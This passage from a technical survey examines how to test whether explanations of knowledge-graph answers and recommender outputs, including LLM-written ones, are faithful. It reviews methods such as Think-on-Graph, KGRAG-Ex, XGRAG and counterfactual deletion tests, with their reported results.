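When a model answers a question from a knowledge graph, the explanation can be a path through the graph. For "Where does the author of P1 work?", the path is P1, *written by*, Ana Ruiz, *works at*, Northern University. A user can look up both facts, but it is harder to establish whether the model relied on them.

### How the facts reach the model

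Large knowledge graphs do not fit in a prompt. Wikidata5m, for example, has over 20 million facts. The developer's software therefore matches the names in the question to entities in the graph, collects facts around or between those entities, and writes each fact as a line of text. It sends these lines and the question to the API model, which writes an answer. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from material that software has looked up.

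*Think-on-Graph* (2023) introduced a method in which the model helps choose the facts. The software lists every relation attached to the starting entity, such as *written by* and *cites*, and the model keeps the few that seem most relevant. The software then lists the entities those relations lead to, and the model again keeps a few. After each round, the model is prompted to assess whether the facts gathered are enough to answer (*A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, 2025). If they aren't, the search goes one step further. The model makes every decision by replying to a text prompt, so the method works without access to its weights.

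In Reasoning on Graphs (Luo and colleagues, 2023), the model plans a sequence of relations, such as *written by* then *works at*, the software fetches the paths that fit, and the model answers from them. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a training-based method. A developer therefore needs the planning model's weights or a provider's fine-tuning service, but could train a small open model to plan and pass the resulting paths to an API model. The method in *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) needs more access to the model and is therefore for open models, because it restricts the model's output to facts in the graph and ranks the options by the model's own scores.

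### The 2024 check of written reasoning

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, tested whether models that answer correctly also reason correctly. They gave six models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, questions from the ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) and GrailQA datasets that take at least two steps to answer. The models wrote out their steps from memory, without a graph, and the researchers compared each step with Freebase, a graph of about 126 million facts.

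For each step, software retrieved the most similar facts and scored the match as

$$\tilde{\tau} = \frac{\tau + \epsilon_h + \epsilon_t}{3}$$

where *τ* is the similarity in meaning between the step and the fact, and *ε<sub>h</sub>* and *ε<sub>t</sub>* measure how fully the step contains the names of the fact's two entities. A step needed a score of 0.7. The reasoning was valid if every step passed, each step began where the previous one ended, and the path led to the correct answer. Suppose a model writes that Leo Brandt wrote P1 and works at Northern University. Its answer is right, but its path is invalid.

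| | CWQ: correct answer | CWQ: valid path | GrailQA: correct answer | GrailQA: valid path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 49.9% | 37.1% | 23.7% | 4.2% |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5% | 15.9% | 18.3% | 1.0% |
| Average of six models | 42.3% | 26.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |

The average gap was 15.76 points on CWQ and 16.44 on GrailQA, so roughly a third of the correct answers on CWQ and almost nine in ten on GrailQA lacked a valid path. Nguyen and colleagues report that the gap widens as models get larger, but on CWQ ChatGPT had a smaller gap than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

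The check rejected a true step if Freebase lacked the fact. When two experts reviewed 100 ChatGPT responses, the software had recognised only 84% of the paths they considered valid, so the real gap was probably somewhat smaller. The check could also accept a false step, because the formula is lenient about relations. If a step contains both names in full, *ε<sub>h</sub>* and *ε<sub>t</sub>* are 1, and a similarity of 0.1 is enough to pass. For example, "Ana Ruiz founded Northern University" could pass because the graph records that she works there. Such errors seem to have been rare, since the experts agreed with about 95% of the paths the software accepted.

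All six models are long out of date, so these figures are only of historical interest. They also describe answers from memory, whereas the systems in this section give the model facts to read.

### Newer measurements

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) measures how often such systems take their answers from the graph. An answer scores 1 if a database query returned it, 0.5 if a query supplied candidates and the model chose among them using its own knowledge, and 0 if the model answered from memory. The knowledge-grounded rate is the average score. The results below are for GPT-4.1 mini. F1 measures the accuracy of the answers, and WebQSP is a set of mostly simpler questions.

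| Method | WebQSP: F1 | WebQSP: grounded | CWQ: F1 | CWQ: grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a graph | 47.7 | 0% | 32.1 | 0% |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5% | 41.2 | 30.3% |
| Plan-on-Graph, which revises its search plan | 64.0 | 63.3% | 42.2 | 37.1% |
| CCoR, the researchers' own method | 78.0 | 90.4% | 57.8 | 69.1% |

Without any graph, the model reached more than four fifths of Think-on-Graph's score on WebQSP. Many of these questions evidently don't require the graph, so a correct answer to one of them is weak evidence for the path shown with it.

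CCoR has the model choose a chain of relations, which the software runs as a database query. One test question was which of Nate Robinson's teams had the fight song "Bow Down to Washington". The first chain found eight teams, and a second chain kept only the one with that song, Washington Huskies football. Think-on-Graph failed to reach the individual teams, so it answered "University of Washington" from the model's memory. It used 32 calls, compared with 6 for CCoR.

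When CCoR takes its answer from a query, the chain of relations is a much better explanation than a path the model only read, because running the chain produced the answer. It still doesn't show why the model chose those relations. When its search fails, CCoR answers from the model's memory instead. On 500 CWQ questions with extra conditions, its grounded rate was 61.9% with GPT-4.1 mini and 77.3% with the newer GPT-5.4 mini. The software records each fallback to memory, so a developer could tell users when it happened.

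These rates can't be compared directly with the 2024 gap because they measure where answers came from, including wrong answers, without any check of written reasoning.

### What a path in the graph proves

An explanation that follows a path in the graph is grounded, because the graph records each fact and together the facts connect the question to the answer. The path does not show that the model used those facts, since software can search for a path after the model has answered. The search may even find a path to a wrong answer. Suppose a model is asked where paper P1's author works and wrongly answers Southern University. If P1 cites P2, and P2's author works at Southern University, a path still connects P1 to that university, and a user would have to notice that it runs through the wrong paper.

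A path may not have influenced the model's answer even if it was in the prompt. In one case from Zhou and colleagues, the model was asked to name Ian Holm's spouse, and the prompt included a retrieved path that correctly named her. The model instead answered "Marriage", probably because of other lines about types of union.

Some systems also add links that the graph does not contain. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) treats the model as a second source of facts when the graph has gaps. In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) instead predict missing links from patterns in the rest of the graph. They found that this helped with several models, which suggests that a stronger model does not by itself make up for missing facts. An explanation that includes such a link should mark it as inferred, because a user who looks it up will not find it in the graph.

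### KGRAG-Ex: removing parts of a path

To find out whether a path mattered, a developer has to change it. Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025), in *KGRAG-Ex*, do this for multiple-choice medical questions. A language model first builds a graph of about 53,000 entities from medical articles, recording the source of each fact. The system then explains an answer in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the entities in the question, and the software finds the shortest path between them in the graph.
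2. The system turns the path into a short paragraph, which guides a search of the articles and forms part of the context for the answer.
3. The model chooses an option.
4. The software removes one node, one edge or one whole fact from the path, and the model answers again. This repeats for each part.
5. The part whose removal changed the chosen option most often becomes the explanation.

The scores are simple counts of changed answers, and Balanos and colleagues do not normalise them.

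In their example, a baby has underdeveloped lungs because of too little amniotic fluid, which was caused by missing kidneys. The question asks whether this is an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The retrieved path connected the lung condition to the lack of fluid through persistent pulmonary hypertension of the newborn. The model chose "an association", but with the hypertension node removed, it chose "a sequence", which is correct. The explanation for users then describes the hypertension as "the most important condition for answering the question". A doctor would probably take this as medical evidence for the answer, but the node had apparently led the model to the wrong one. Such an explanation should therefore also state what the model answered without the node.

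The baseline was RAG-Ex, an earlier method by Sudhi and colleagues that removes pieces of the retrieved text, here five tokens at a time. KGRAG-Ex needed about 20 calls per question compared with RAG-Ex's 65 on one dataset, and 19 compared with 61 on the other. It used roughly half to three fifths as many tokens. The comparison covered only efficiency, so it does not show which method more reliably finds what truly influenced the answer.

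Other results are harder to interpret. Removing whole facts accounted for 57 of 128 cases on one dataset and 23 of 37 on the other, more than removing nodes or edges. These shares don't show how often each kind of removal changed the answer. Diseases were among the most influential node types, but they also make up 31% of the graph.

### XGRAG: scoring free-text answers

*XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to free-text answers. It retrieves a small graph for the question and merges duplicate entities, such as "Watson" and "Dr. Watson", because otherwise deleting one would leave the other in place. Without merging, the explanations' F1 score on one story fell from 0.71 to 0.41.

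The model then gives a baseline answer, *a*<sub>0</sub>. The software changes one component *p* by removing a node with all its edges, removing a single edge, or replacing an entity's name with a synonym. The model answers again, giving *a<sub>p</sub>*. The component's importance is the difference in meaning between the two answers, divided by the largest difference for that question:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(p) = 1 - \mathrm{sim}(a_0, a_p), \qquad \mathrm{Imp}_{\mathrm{norm}}(p) = \frac{\mathrm{Imp}(p)}{\max_{p'} \mathrm{Imp}(p')}$$

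Suppose removing the *written by* edge changes the answer about P1's author by 0.60, removing *works at* changes it by 0.48, and removing a citation changes it by 0.03. Dividing by the largest change gives normalised scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.05. If the largest change for another question were only 0.03, that component would also score 1, even though the change could be due to a slight rewording of the answer. A developer should therefore also publish the raw scores and the difference between two answers to the unchanged prompt.

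Li and colleagues compared XGRAG with RAG-Ex on questions about stories and trivia. MRR stands for mean reciprocal rank.

| Method | What it removes | F1 | MRR | Precision in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Ex | Words | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| RAG-Ex | Sentences | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| XGRAG | Nodes | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| XGRAG | Edges | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.22 |

The headline improvement of 14.81% is the rise in F1 from 0.54 to 0.62. Removing sentences gave better precision in the top 10% than removing edges did, although Li and colleagues write that XGRAG does best on every metric.

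A more serious problem is that the evaluation counts a component as truly relevant if its text resembles the model's answer. For the answer "Northern University", the fact that Ana Ruiz works there would count, but the fact that she wrote P1 might not, even though both are needed to answer the question from the graph. A method that correctly identified both facts could lose points for the second. The scores therefore measure how well XGRAG finds components that resemble the answer, which is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

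Like leave-one-out, XGRAG requires one extra run for each node or edge it tests. To limit the computation, it uses the retrieval system LightRAG. According to the LightRAG paper, retrieval takes one call and under 100 tokens per question, compared with about 610,000 tokens for an earlier system, GraphRAG. XGRAG needs only the model's text output, but the experiments used five open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, so its performance with large API-only models is unknown.

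### Deleting what the system cites

An explanation that cites particular facts can be tested by deleting those facts and asking the question again. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) applied this test to an agent that explores a graph and then cites the entities behind its answer. The agent typically visited 10 to 12 entities and cited about two. The researchers first excluded questions that the model could answer without the graph, which left 25. They ran three versions of the agent: one without restrictions, one that had to submit its evidence before its answer, and one that could cite only entities it had visited.

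| Change to the graph | Correct: unrestricted | Correct: evidence first | Correct: visited only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Cited entities removed | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Same number of uncited items removed at random | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Everything except cited entities removed | 17 | 7 | 6 |

Removing the cited entities hurt the agents' answers far more than removing others, so the citations were usually informative. They were also incomplete, since two of the three agents failed most questions when they had only the entities they had cited. The agent that had to give its evidence first still had this problem, falling from 20 correct answers to 7.

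With the cited entities removed, the unrestricted agent still correctly answered 6 of the 19 questions it got right the first time, along with 3 it had got wrong. A new run can differ by chance, as the 3 new correct answers suggest, and all these figures are rough because there were only 25 questions.

The effect of deleting a fact also depends on its position. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) deleted up to 30% of the facts supplied with each of 1,050 questions. Deleting facts near the answer lowered the F1 scores of 13 systems by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Deleting facts near the entity in the question lowered scores by at most 4.2 points and sometimes raised them. Part of the larger drop may occur because deleting the facts around an answer can remove its name from the prompt.

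In KGRAG-Ex, by contrast, removing parts of the path near its start changed the answer most often. The two results are compatible because both ends of a KGRAG-Ex path usually come from the question, while the possible answers are listed separately.

Wang and colleagues also found that losing facts near the answer lowered four open models' scores by an average of 26.7 points when the supplied graph was small, but by only 7.4 when it was large. Larger graphs probably offer more alternative paths. A correct answer after a deletion is therefore weaker evidence against the cited path in a dense graph than in a sparse one.

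### A two-step question that survives deletion

Suppose the model answers "Northern University" to the question about P1's author in 96 of 100 runs and cites the path through Ana Ruiz. The developer then deletes both facts on that path from the prompt, and the model still gives that answer in 88 runs.

One possible cause is an alternative path, since the prompt might also include the facts that P1 was *produced at* the Imaging Lab and that the lab is *part of* Northern University. The other is memorization, since the paper and its author's affiliation may have been in the model's training data. The deletion alone cannot distinguish between the two.

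The most informative further query changes the alternative path instead of deleting it. With the cited path still missing, the developer edits the prompt to say that the Imaging Lab is part of Southern University. A model that follows the alternative path should now answer "Southern University", while one that relies on memory should still answer "Northern University". As a second check, the developer can ask the question with no facts in the prompt. The invented results below illustrate each cause.

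| Prompt | "Northern University" if the alternative path is the cause | "Northern University" if memory is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| All facts | 96 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Cited path deleted | 88 | 88 |
| Cited path deleted, lab moved to Southern University | 5, with 83 for "Southern University" | 86 |
| Question only | 6 | 85 |

The question-only prompt can miss facts the model recalls only with a cue, such as the name of the Imaging Lab. The developer also may not know which alternative paths exist. Replacing every name in the question and the facts with a random code avoids both problems. If Northern University becomes "E52" and the model still answers "E52" without the cited path, it must have found or guessed the answer from the remaining facts.

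Zhou and colleagues used codes such as 139 in place of names in a benchmark called BRINK. They deleted the fact that directly answered each question but kept other facts from which the answer could be inferred. For "Who is 139's brother?", they removed the *brother of* fact and kept the facts that 139 is the father of 14 and that 205 is the uncle of 14. All six systems they tested found the affected answers less often after the deletion, and the systems without special training lost the most. Scores rose considerably when real names replaced the codes. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to memory, although names may also make it easier for a model to judge which facts are relevant.

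These queries don't rule out that the model used the cited path in the original run and relied on the lab, or on memory, only after the deletion. To test this, the developer restores all the facts and changes only the cited path, so that Ana Ruiz works at Southern University. If most answers switch to "Southern University", the model follows the cited path when both paths are available. If they stay the same, the path probably had little influence, though the model might also have resolved the conflict in favor of the lab's address.

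The developer must also decide whether to delete facts from the prompt or from the graph. Deleting them from the prompt tests how the model used the facts it received, while deleting them from the graph tests the whole system, which may then retrieve other facts, as the agents that Terrenzi and colleagues studied could. Testing the whole system can take many more model calls. Running four versions of a prompt 100 times each takes 400 calls, but Think-on-Graph averaged 19.4 calls per question on CWQ, so repeating its search for each run would take almost 7,800.

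## Explaining recommendations

A recommendation predicts a link that does not exist yet, so a user cannot check it against recorded facts as they can an answer from a knowledge graph. The recommender gives each item *i* a score *s*(*i* | *H<sub>u</sub>*) based on the history *H<sub>u</sub>*, the items that user *u* has already bought, watched or rated. It then shows the user the *K* items with the highest scores. A faithful explanation has to name what raised the recommended item's score.

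### Who chose the item

If an API-only model picks the item, the reasons it gives are a self-explanation, and a developer can test them like any other. Suppose the library's software sends a model one reader's saved papers and 20 candidates, and the model picks P1 "because you saved P2". The developer can delete P2 from the history and repeat the query. The developer can also keep the same candidates and substitute a different reader's history. If the model still picks P1 in most runs, its choice probably depends more on P1's general appeal or place in the list than on anything the first reader saved.

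A catalogue of millions of items does not fit in a prompt, so a separate recommender often makes the choice and the language model only writes the explanation. To be faithful, the explanation must then describe how the recommender chose. An explanation that describes exactly how the language model would have chosen could still be wrong about the actual decision.

*RecExplainer* (Lei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) measured how well a language model can guess such decisions from outside. The recommender was SASRec, which predicts a user's next item from the sequence of earlier ones. GPT-4 received a user's history and two solved examples, then named five items. These included SASRec's top choice for 11% of users on Amazon video games, 9% on films and television, and 30% on the games platform Steam. GPT-4 also judged whether SASRec would rate an item high or low, and was right 59% to 63% of the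 time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4 is now old, and a current model could read far more than two examples. Still, a model that cannot predict a recommender's choices is unlikely to explain them correctly.

### What the language model has to work from

The remedy is to give the language model information about the recommender. LANE, RecExplainer and G-Refer each do this differently, but only LANE ran on a closed model.

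| System | What the language model receives | Language model | Closed model possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LANE | History, five inferred preferences with weights, chosen item | GPT-3.5 | Yes |
| RecExplainer | Training on the recommender's outputs, and in two versions its internal numbers for users and items | Vicuna 7B | Not with the internal numbers |
| G-Refer | User and item profiles, similar users and items, paths through the graph | LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 8B | Not as tested, because it fine-tunes the model |

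*LANE* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) first has GPT-3.5 read the titles in a user's history and write five preferences, such as "Action-oriented gameplay". A small text encoder turns these into numbers. An added layer then compares them with *q*, the list of numbers SASRec uses to summarize the history, and weights each preference. Finally, GPT-3.5 receives the history, the preferences, the weights and the item, and writes an explanation in four steps.

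The weights come from a trained part of the recommender, which is more than GPT-3.5 could know by itself. But they show only how the layer divided its attention among the five preferences, and they add up to 1 even if the preferences hardly matter. In simplified form, the score of item *i* is

$$s(i) = m_i \cdot \bigl(q + a(q, P)\bigr)$$

where *m<sub>i</sub>* represents the item's title and *a*(*q*, *P*) collects the terms that involve the preferences *P*. The term *q* reaches the score directly, so SASRec's own summary of the history can decide the ranking whatever the preferences say. A developer could test this by substituting another user's preferences and checking whether the ranking changes.

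GPT-3.5 also adds its own ratings. For the game *Far Cry 2*, it rated the fit with "Action-oriented gameplay" at 0.7 and the chance that the user would play the game as "Medium". Zhao and colleagues describe these steps as a simulation of the recommender, but the ratings come from GPT-3.5. The added layer also changes the recommendations. With SASRec, the layer raised a standard ranking score by 3% on MovieLens, a film dataset, and by 24% on Amazon beauty products. The explanations therefore concern the modified recommender, and a company that kept its original one could not use them. Experts rated the explanations for qualities such as clarity, logic and trust, none of which measures faithfulness.

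RecExplainer trains a language model to imitate the recommender SASRec. One version learns from text alone. Given a user's history, it has to name the item SASRec would choose, rank candidates as SASRec would, and identify which items SASRec scores high or low. A second version receives SASRec's internal numbers in place of the titles, and a hybrid receives both. The text-only version could in principle run on a closed model whose provider offers fine-tuning, but an ordinary API can't accept the internal numbers that the other two versions need.

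A model that imitates the recommender well is meant to explain it by explaining itself. This requires the self-explanation to be faithful too, and two models can agree on every item for different reasons. On video games, the version with only internal numbers agreed with SASRec about high and low scores slightly more often than the hybrid did, in 94% of cases against 92%, but GPT-4 rated its explanations lower, at an average of 1.67 out of 3 against 2.52. The version with only internal numbers had invented purchases, probably because those numbers do not preserve the titles in a user's history.

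Lei and colleagues also trained a small network to predict SASRec's scores from the explanations. Its mean squared error on video games was 1.28 with the hybrid's explanations and 3.48 with ChatGPT's. This resembles the prediction test for self-explanations, but the explanation prompt also asked whether the user would like the item, so the network may have learned mainly from the "yes" or "no".

In *G-Refer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explicitly treat recommendation as link prediction. They train a GNN on the graph of users and items, then look for the edges that matter most to its prediction and join them into short paths. One example path runs from a user to *Iron Man*, to another user who watched it, and then to *Doctor Strange*. They convert two such paths to text and add profiles of similar users and items. A developer could send the same text to a closed model, although Li and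 colleagues tested only models they had fine-tuned.

The paths are evidence about the GNN. If a different recommender chose the item, they may be unrelated to its choice. They also contributed little to the scores. On Yelp reviews, G-Refer's texts had a similarity of 0.400 to the reference explanations, compared with 0.388 for a version without retrieved paths or neighbours. Most of the similarity evidently came from the profiles and the fine-tuning.

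### What user reviews teach a model

The reference explanations in this field usually come from reviews that users wrote. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, object that a review records a customer's opinion, whereas an explanation should report the system's reasoning. The training objective shows the problem. A model that learns to write the review *e<sub>ui</sub>* of item *i* by user *u* minimises

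$$-\sum_{(u,i)} \log P(e_{ui} \mid u, i)$$

and no term refers to the recommender's decision. If a company replaced its recommender with one that picked the same items for other reasons, the training data would stay the same, and so would the explanations. Some models learn to predict ratings and write reviews with the same network, which ties the two together loosely, but even then nothing rewards the text for reporting what produced the rating.

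The resulting texts often read like fragments of reviews. PETER, an older model, produced "the pool is nice" for a hotel and, for a film, a sentence about not being a fan of Mel Gibson. On TripAdvisor data, only 8% of its sentences were unique. Reviews also describe what happened after the purchase, such as a waiter being rude, and the recommender could not have had that information when it made its choice.

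FIRE still uses reviews, but as data about users and items. GPT-4.1 mini extracts the needs and features mentioned in past reviews, and the software groups them into categories. A recommender built from decision trees then predicts whether the user's opinion of an item will be positive, neutral or negative. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, scores how much each category contributed to that prediction. A language model writes the explanation from the prediction and the highest-scoring categories. This step doesn't require access to the model's weights, so the model can be closed. The recommender was about as accurate as the best of the review-writing models, with F1 scores of 0.73, 0.72 and 0.65 on three datasets, compared with 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63.

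This design gives the language model real evidence about the decision, but the evaluation does not show whether the final text preserves that evidence. Sani and colleagues compared the needs and features in each explanation with those in the user's review, even though they had rejected that standard. FIRE matched the user's need in 50% to 57% of cases and the item's feature in 24% to 50%.

Their rules for a good explanation can also conflict with faithfulness. They require every text to connect a user need with an item feature, and count a text that lacks either as a failure. But when all the influential categories describe the user, an accurate text would not mention an item feature. A language model that followed the rules strictly would have to add one that had little influence.

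### True, suitable and faithful

Suppose the library recommends P1 to a reader who saved P2 and P3 and is interested in images but not in how models train. The recommender chose P1 because other readers who saved P2 and P3 also saved it.

| Explanation | True? | Fits the reader's interests? | Reports what drove the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P1 presents a new X-ray scanner." | No | Perhaps | No |
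| "P1 covers the training of transformers." | Yes | No | No |
| "P1 analyses medical images, as P2 does." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Readers who saved P2 and P3 also saved P1." | Yes | Does not mention them | Yes |

Most readers would probably prefer the third explanation. Each property needs its own test, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

### Testing the facts

Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, tested six models on five categories of Amazon products. A language model, Llama 3 8B, first split each real review into single statements, about five per review, and dropped irrelevant remarks. From a review of a sweater, for example, it kept "the material feels cheap" and left out that the sweater was a gift. The software joined these statements into a reference explanation *e*. It then split each generated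 explanation into statements *s′*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s′<sub>n</sub>*, and another Llama model scored how well the reference supported each one. Precision is the average:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(s'_k, e)$$

If a generated text makes four statements and the review supports one, its precision is 25%. Recall measures how much of the review the generated text covers.

Precision ranged from 4.4% to 32.9%, and recall from 0.3% to 29.9%. Yet the same texts got excellent scores, between 0.81 and 0.90, on BERTScore, a common measure that compares the meanings of words. A text that calls the material soft uses much the same vocabulary as a review that calls it cheap, so its similarity score can easily be high despite the error.

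In these results, a "fact" is something this user wrote about this item. A true statement, such as that a sweater is machine-washable, counts against the model if the reviewer never mentioned it, so the results do not mean that more than two thirds of the statements were false. A second measure gives stronger evidence of errors because it includes contradictions. It matched each generated statement with the most favourable statement from the review and subtracted the probability of contradiction from that of support. For XRec, the newest of the six models, the average was negative in four of the five categories, meaning that its statements contradicted the reviews more than they agreed with them. XRec uses Llama 2 7B, and a current API-only model would very likely make fewer mistakes.

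### Testing the fit with a user's preferences

An explanation can be true but give a reason the user doesn't care about. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes warm, comforting films. The recommender suggests a prison drama with themes of hope, but justifies the choice by citing the film's realistic portrayal of suffering.

To measure such cases, the study extracts the features that each explanation mentions. A feature is a factual error if it is not among the item's known attributes. It is a preference error if the user has never praised it and it is unlike the features the user has praised, meaning that its cosine similarity to their average is below 0.4. The second condition allows for new interests. If one of the four features in an explanation is a preference error, the explanation's preference error rate is 25%.

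| Method | Books: factual errors | Books: preference errors | Yelp: factual errors | Yelp: preference errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2ER | 35.2% | 49.8% | 46.3% | 59.1% |
| MAPLE | 29.5% | 42.1% | 32.4% | 35.9% |
| G-Refer | 11.2% | 45.5% | 18.6% | 55.2% |
| PURE | 9.8% | 16.8% | 7.3% | 12.1% |

All the methods used Llama 3.1 8B. G-Refer's explanations contained few factual errors, but about half of the features they mentioned did not fit the user. Its explanation for recommending the novel *Eleanor Oliphant Is Completely Fine* to a reader of *Little Women* and *Anne of Green Gables* cited the "stress and pressure of modern office culture". The explanation from PURE, the study's own method, cited inner growth and subtle humour instead. Before the language model writes an explanation, PURE searches a knowledge graph for paths between the user's history and the item, and keeps those that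 are specific and close to the user's interests. When PURE could use only the item's direct attributes, factual errors on books fell slightly, to 9.1%, but preference errors doubled to 34.5%.

PURE selects paths by their similarity to the user's history. The test probably favours PURE, because it scores features in much the same way. Human judgements give the measure some independent support. Fifteen graduate students compared explanations from PURE and G-Refer on 450 pairs, with three students judging each pair. The explanation they found closer to the user's preferences also had the lower error rate in 74.5% to 84.2% of cases, depending on the dataset.

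Wang and Liu count preference fit as part of an explanation's faithfulness, but an explanation can be faithful, in the sense of correctly reporting what drove the output, without fitting the user's preferences. If the recommender picked the prison drama because viewers of other bleak films liked it, the explanation about suffering may be the accurate one, and the user can see from its poor fit that the recommender has misjudged them. A system that replaces it with a remark about hope hides the mistake. The user would then be more likely to accept a bad recommendation and less likely to correct it.

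### Testing what drove the choice

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, tested whether explanations match a recommender's behaviour. Their system, RecPIE, predicts how a person will rate places on Google Maps. For each place, Llama 3.1 8B writes one reason why the person might like it and one why they might not. A neural network receives both reasons, in numerical form, along with data about the person, the place and past visits, and predicts the rating *ŷ*. If the actual rating is *y*, the language model earns the reward

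$$R = \frac{1}{1 + |\hat{y} - y|}$$

If the actual rating is 5, a prediction of 4.8 earns a reward of 0.83, and a prediction of 3 earns 0.33. Over many rounds, the model learns to write reasons that make the predictions more accurate. RecPIE's typical error was 3.3% smaller than that of the best of 21 other systems. This training requires access to the language model's weights. The researchers chose an open model partly because location histories are too sensitive to send to an outside provider.

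Like TAPE's explanations, the reasons are an input to the network, so they can improve its predictions without describing them correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and tested faithfulness separately.

In the main test, the software deletes a place named in the explanation from the history of past visits, keeps the explanation fixed and records how far the predicted rating moves. It then repeats this with a randomly chosen place that the explanation did not name. On average across the test cases, deleting a named place moved the rating 1.71 times as far as deleting an unnamed one, the highest ratio among the systems compared.

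The explanations therefore name influential places more often than chance would, but even with a ratio of 1.71, the unnamed places can account for most of the movement in the rating. Suppose a history has ten places and the explanation names two. If deleting a named place moves the rating by 0.171 and deleting any other moves it by 0.1, the two named places account for only 30% of the total movement. The test also lacks a simple baseline. Llama may name places that resemble the candidate, and similar places would probably matter to almost any recommender. A rule that always named the two most similar places might reach the same ratio without any information about the network.

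In a second test, the software replaced one of a user's past visits with another user's, had the model write new reasons, and checked whether large changes in the rating went with large changes in the text. RecPIE was again among the best systems. Some of the agreement between rating and text comes from RecPIE's design, because the new text goes into the network and can change the rating by itself.

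Wang and colleagues asked 566 participants to imagine having visited ten places, and showed them a new place with explanations from five systems. Participants chose RecPIE's explanation as the most informative 61.5% of the time, compared with 16.6% for PETER's and 10.2% for the one from Llama without the special training. Because participants could not see how any system had produced its prediction, and the history was not their own, their preference is evidence of plausibility. The ratio of 1.71 is the better guide to faithfulness.

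The deletion test doesn't require access to the language model. A company that operates its own recommender can use the test on reasons from any API-only model, as long as the text names items from the history.

### Counterfactual histories

Another approach starts from a measured effect and uses the language model only to describe it. The software looks for a set of past items *C<sub>u</sub>* whose removal pushes the top recommendation *i*\* out of the list:

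$$C_u \subseteq H_u \quad \text{such that} \quad i^{*} \notin \mathrm{Top}_K(H_u \setminus C_u)$$

The result is true by construction because the recommender has run on the shortened history, but the set of removed items is usually large. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways to find such a set for a film recommender trained on MovieLens, with a list of five recommendations. A search counted as a failure if it had to remove more than 50 films.

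| Method | Success rate | Average number of films removed |
|---|---|---|
| ACCENT | 99% | 10.4 |
| SPINRec | 100% | 12.3 |
| LXR | 93% | 15.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 96% | 16.2 |
| Jaccard similarity | 95% | 16.4 |
| LIME-RS | 84% | 18.5 |
| SHAP | 76% | 20.8 |

At most 7% of the successful sets contained fewer than three films. A message that says "Because you watched" followed by one title would therefore seldom name enough films to explain a recommendation. Many of the longer sets were also larger than necessary, since ACCENT needed on average only half as many films as SHAP.

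LXR uses the recommender's gradients to learn which past items matter, so it needs access to the recommender's internals. The two similarity methods don't need this access, because they remove the films most like the recommended one. On this dataset, they succeeded slightly more often than LXR and removed almost the same number of films, so LXR's extra information about the recommender brought little visible benefit.

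A list of 16 films is tedious to read, so Cahlik and colleagues had a language model summarise it. They gave the model the genres and release years of up to 20 films from the removed set and up to 20 from the rest of the history. They withheld the titles so that the model could not use facts about the films from its training data. The model then completed the phrase "Because you watched". The researchers measured correctness, the share of removed films that match the description, and informativeness, which is that share minus the share of other films that match.

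These examples come from ACCENT's sets and Ministral 8B, a small open model. The shares are estimates from a classifier that the researchers trained on human judgements.

| Description | Removed films that match | Other films that match | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "drama films from 1960s to 1990s" | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| "mystery and action films from 1970s to 1990s" | 40% | 15% | 1 |
| "comedy and drama films from 1990s" | 53% | 45% | 1 |
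| "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s" | 25% | 45% | 1 |

The last description is well written but misleading, because it fits the films that did not matter better than those that did. The first description separates the two groups best but got the lowest score for language.

Additional training on pairs of better and worse descriptions helped. With SPINRec's sets and Qwen3 8B, it raised correctness from 0.39 to 0.50 and informativeness from 0.15 to 0.22. The average description still did not match half of the removed films. A developer with an API-only model could do this training only if the provider offers fine-tuning, and would otherwise have to rely on the prompt. Larger models might well do better, but the restriction to genres and years limits any model. If the removed films mattered because the same people watched them, no combination of genre and decade will describe them accurately.

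Even the best of these descriptions covers many films outside the removed set. Suppose a user has watched 150 films and the removed set contains 10. The description "drama films from 1960s to 1990s" would match 5 films in the set and 14 of the other 140. A reader would take it to mean all 19 films, most of which were not removed in the original test.

The developer can test the description as a counterfactual by removing all 19 films that match it and running the recommender again. If the recommendation disappears, the description is accurate. If the recommendation remains, the developer should show the user the original list, or a shorter one from a better search, instead of the description. Removing 19 random films, several times, shows how often a cut of that size would also make the recommendation disappear.

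## Combining measured influence with generated text

A self-explanation takes one call but may be wrong. Tests of influence are more reliable, but they can take hundreds of calls and produce only numbers. To combine the two, developers can use the model's stated reasons to choose which tests to run, or use a language model to turn test results into readable text.

### Self-explanations and tests on the same decisions

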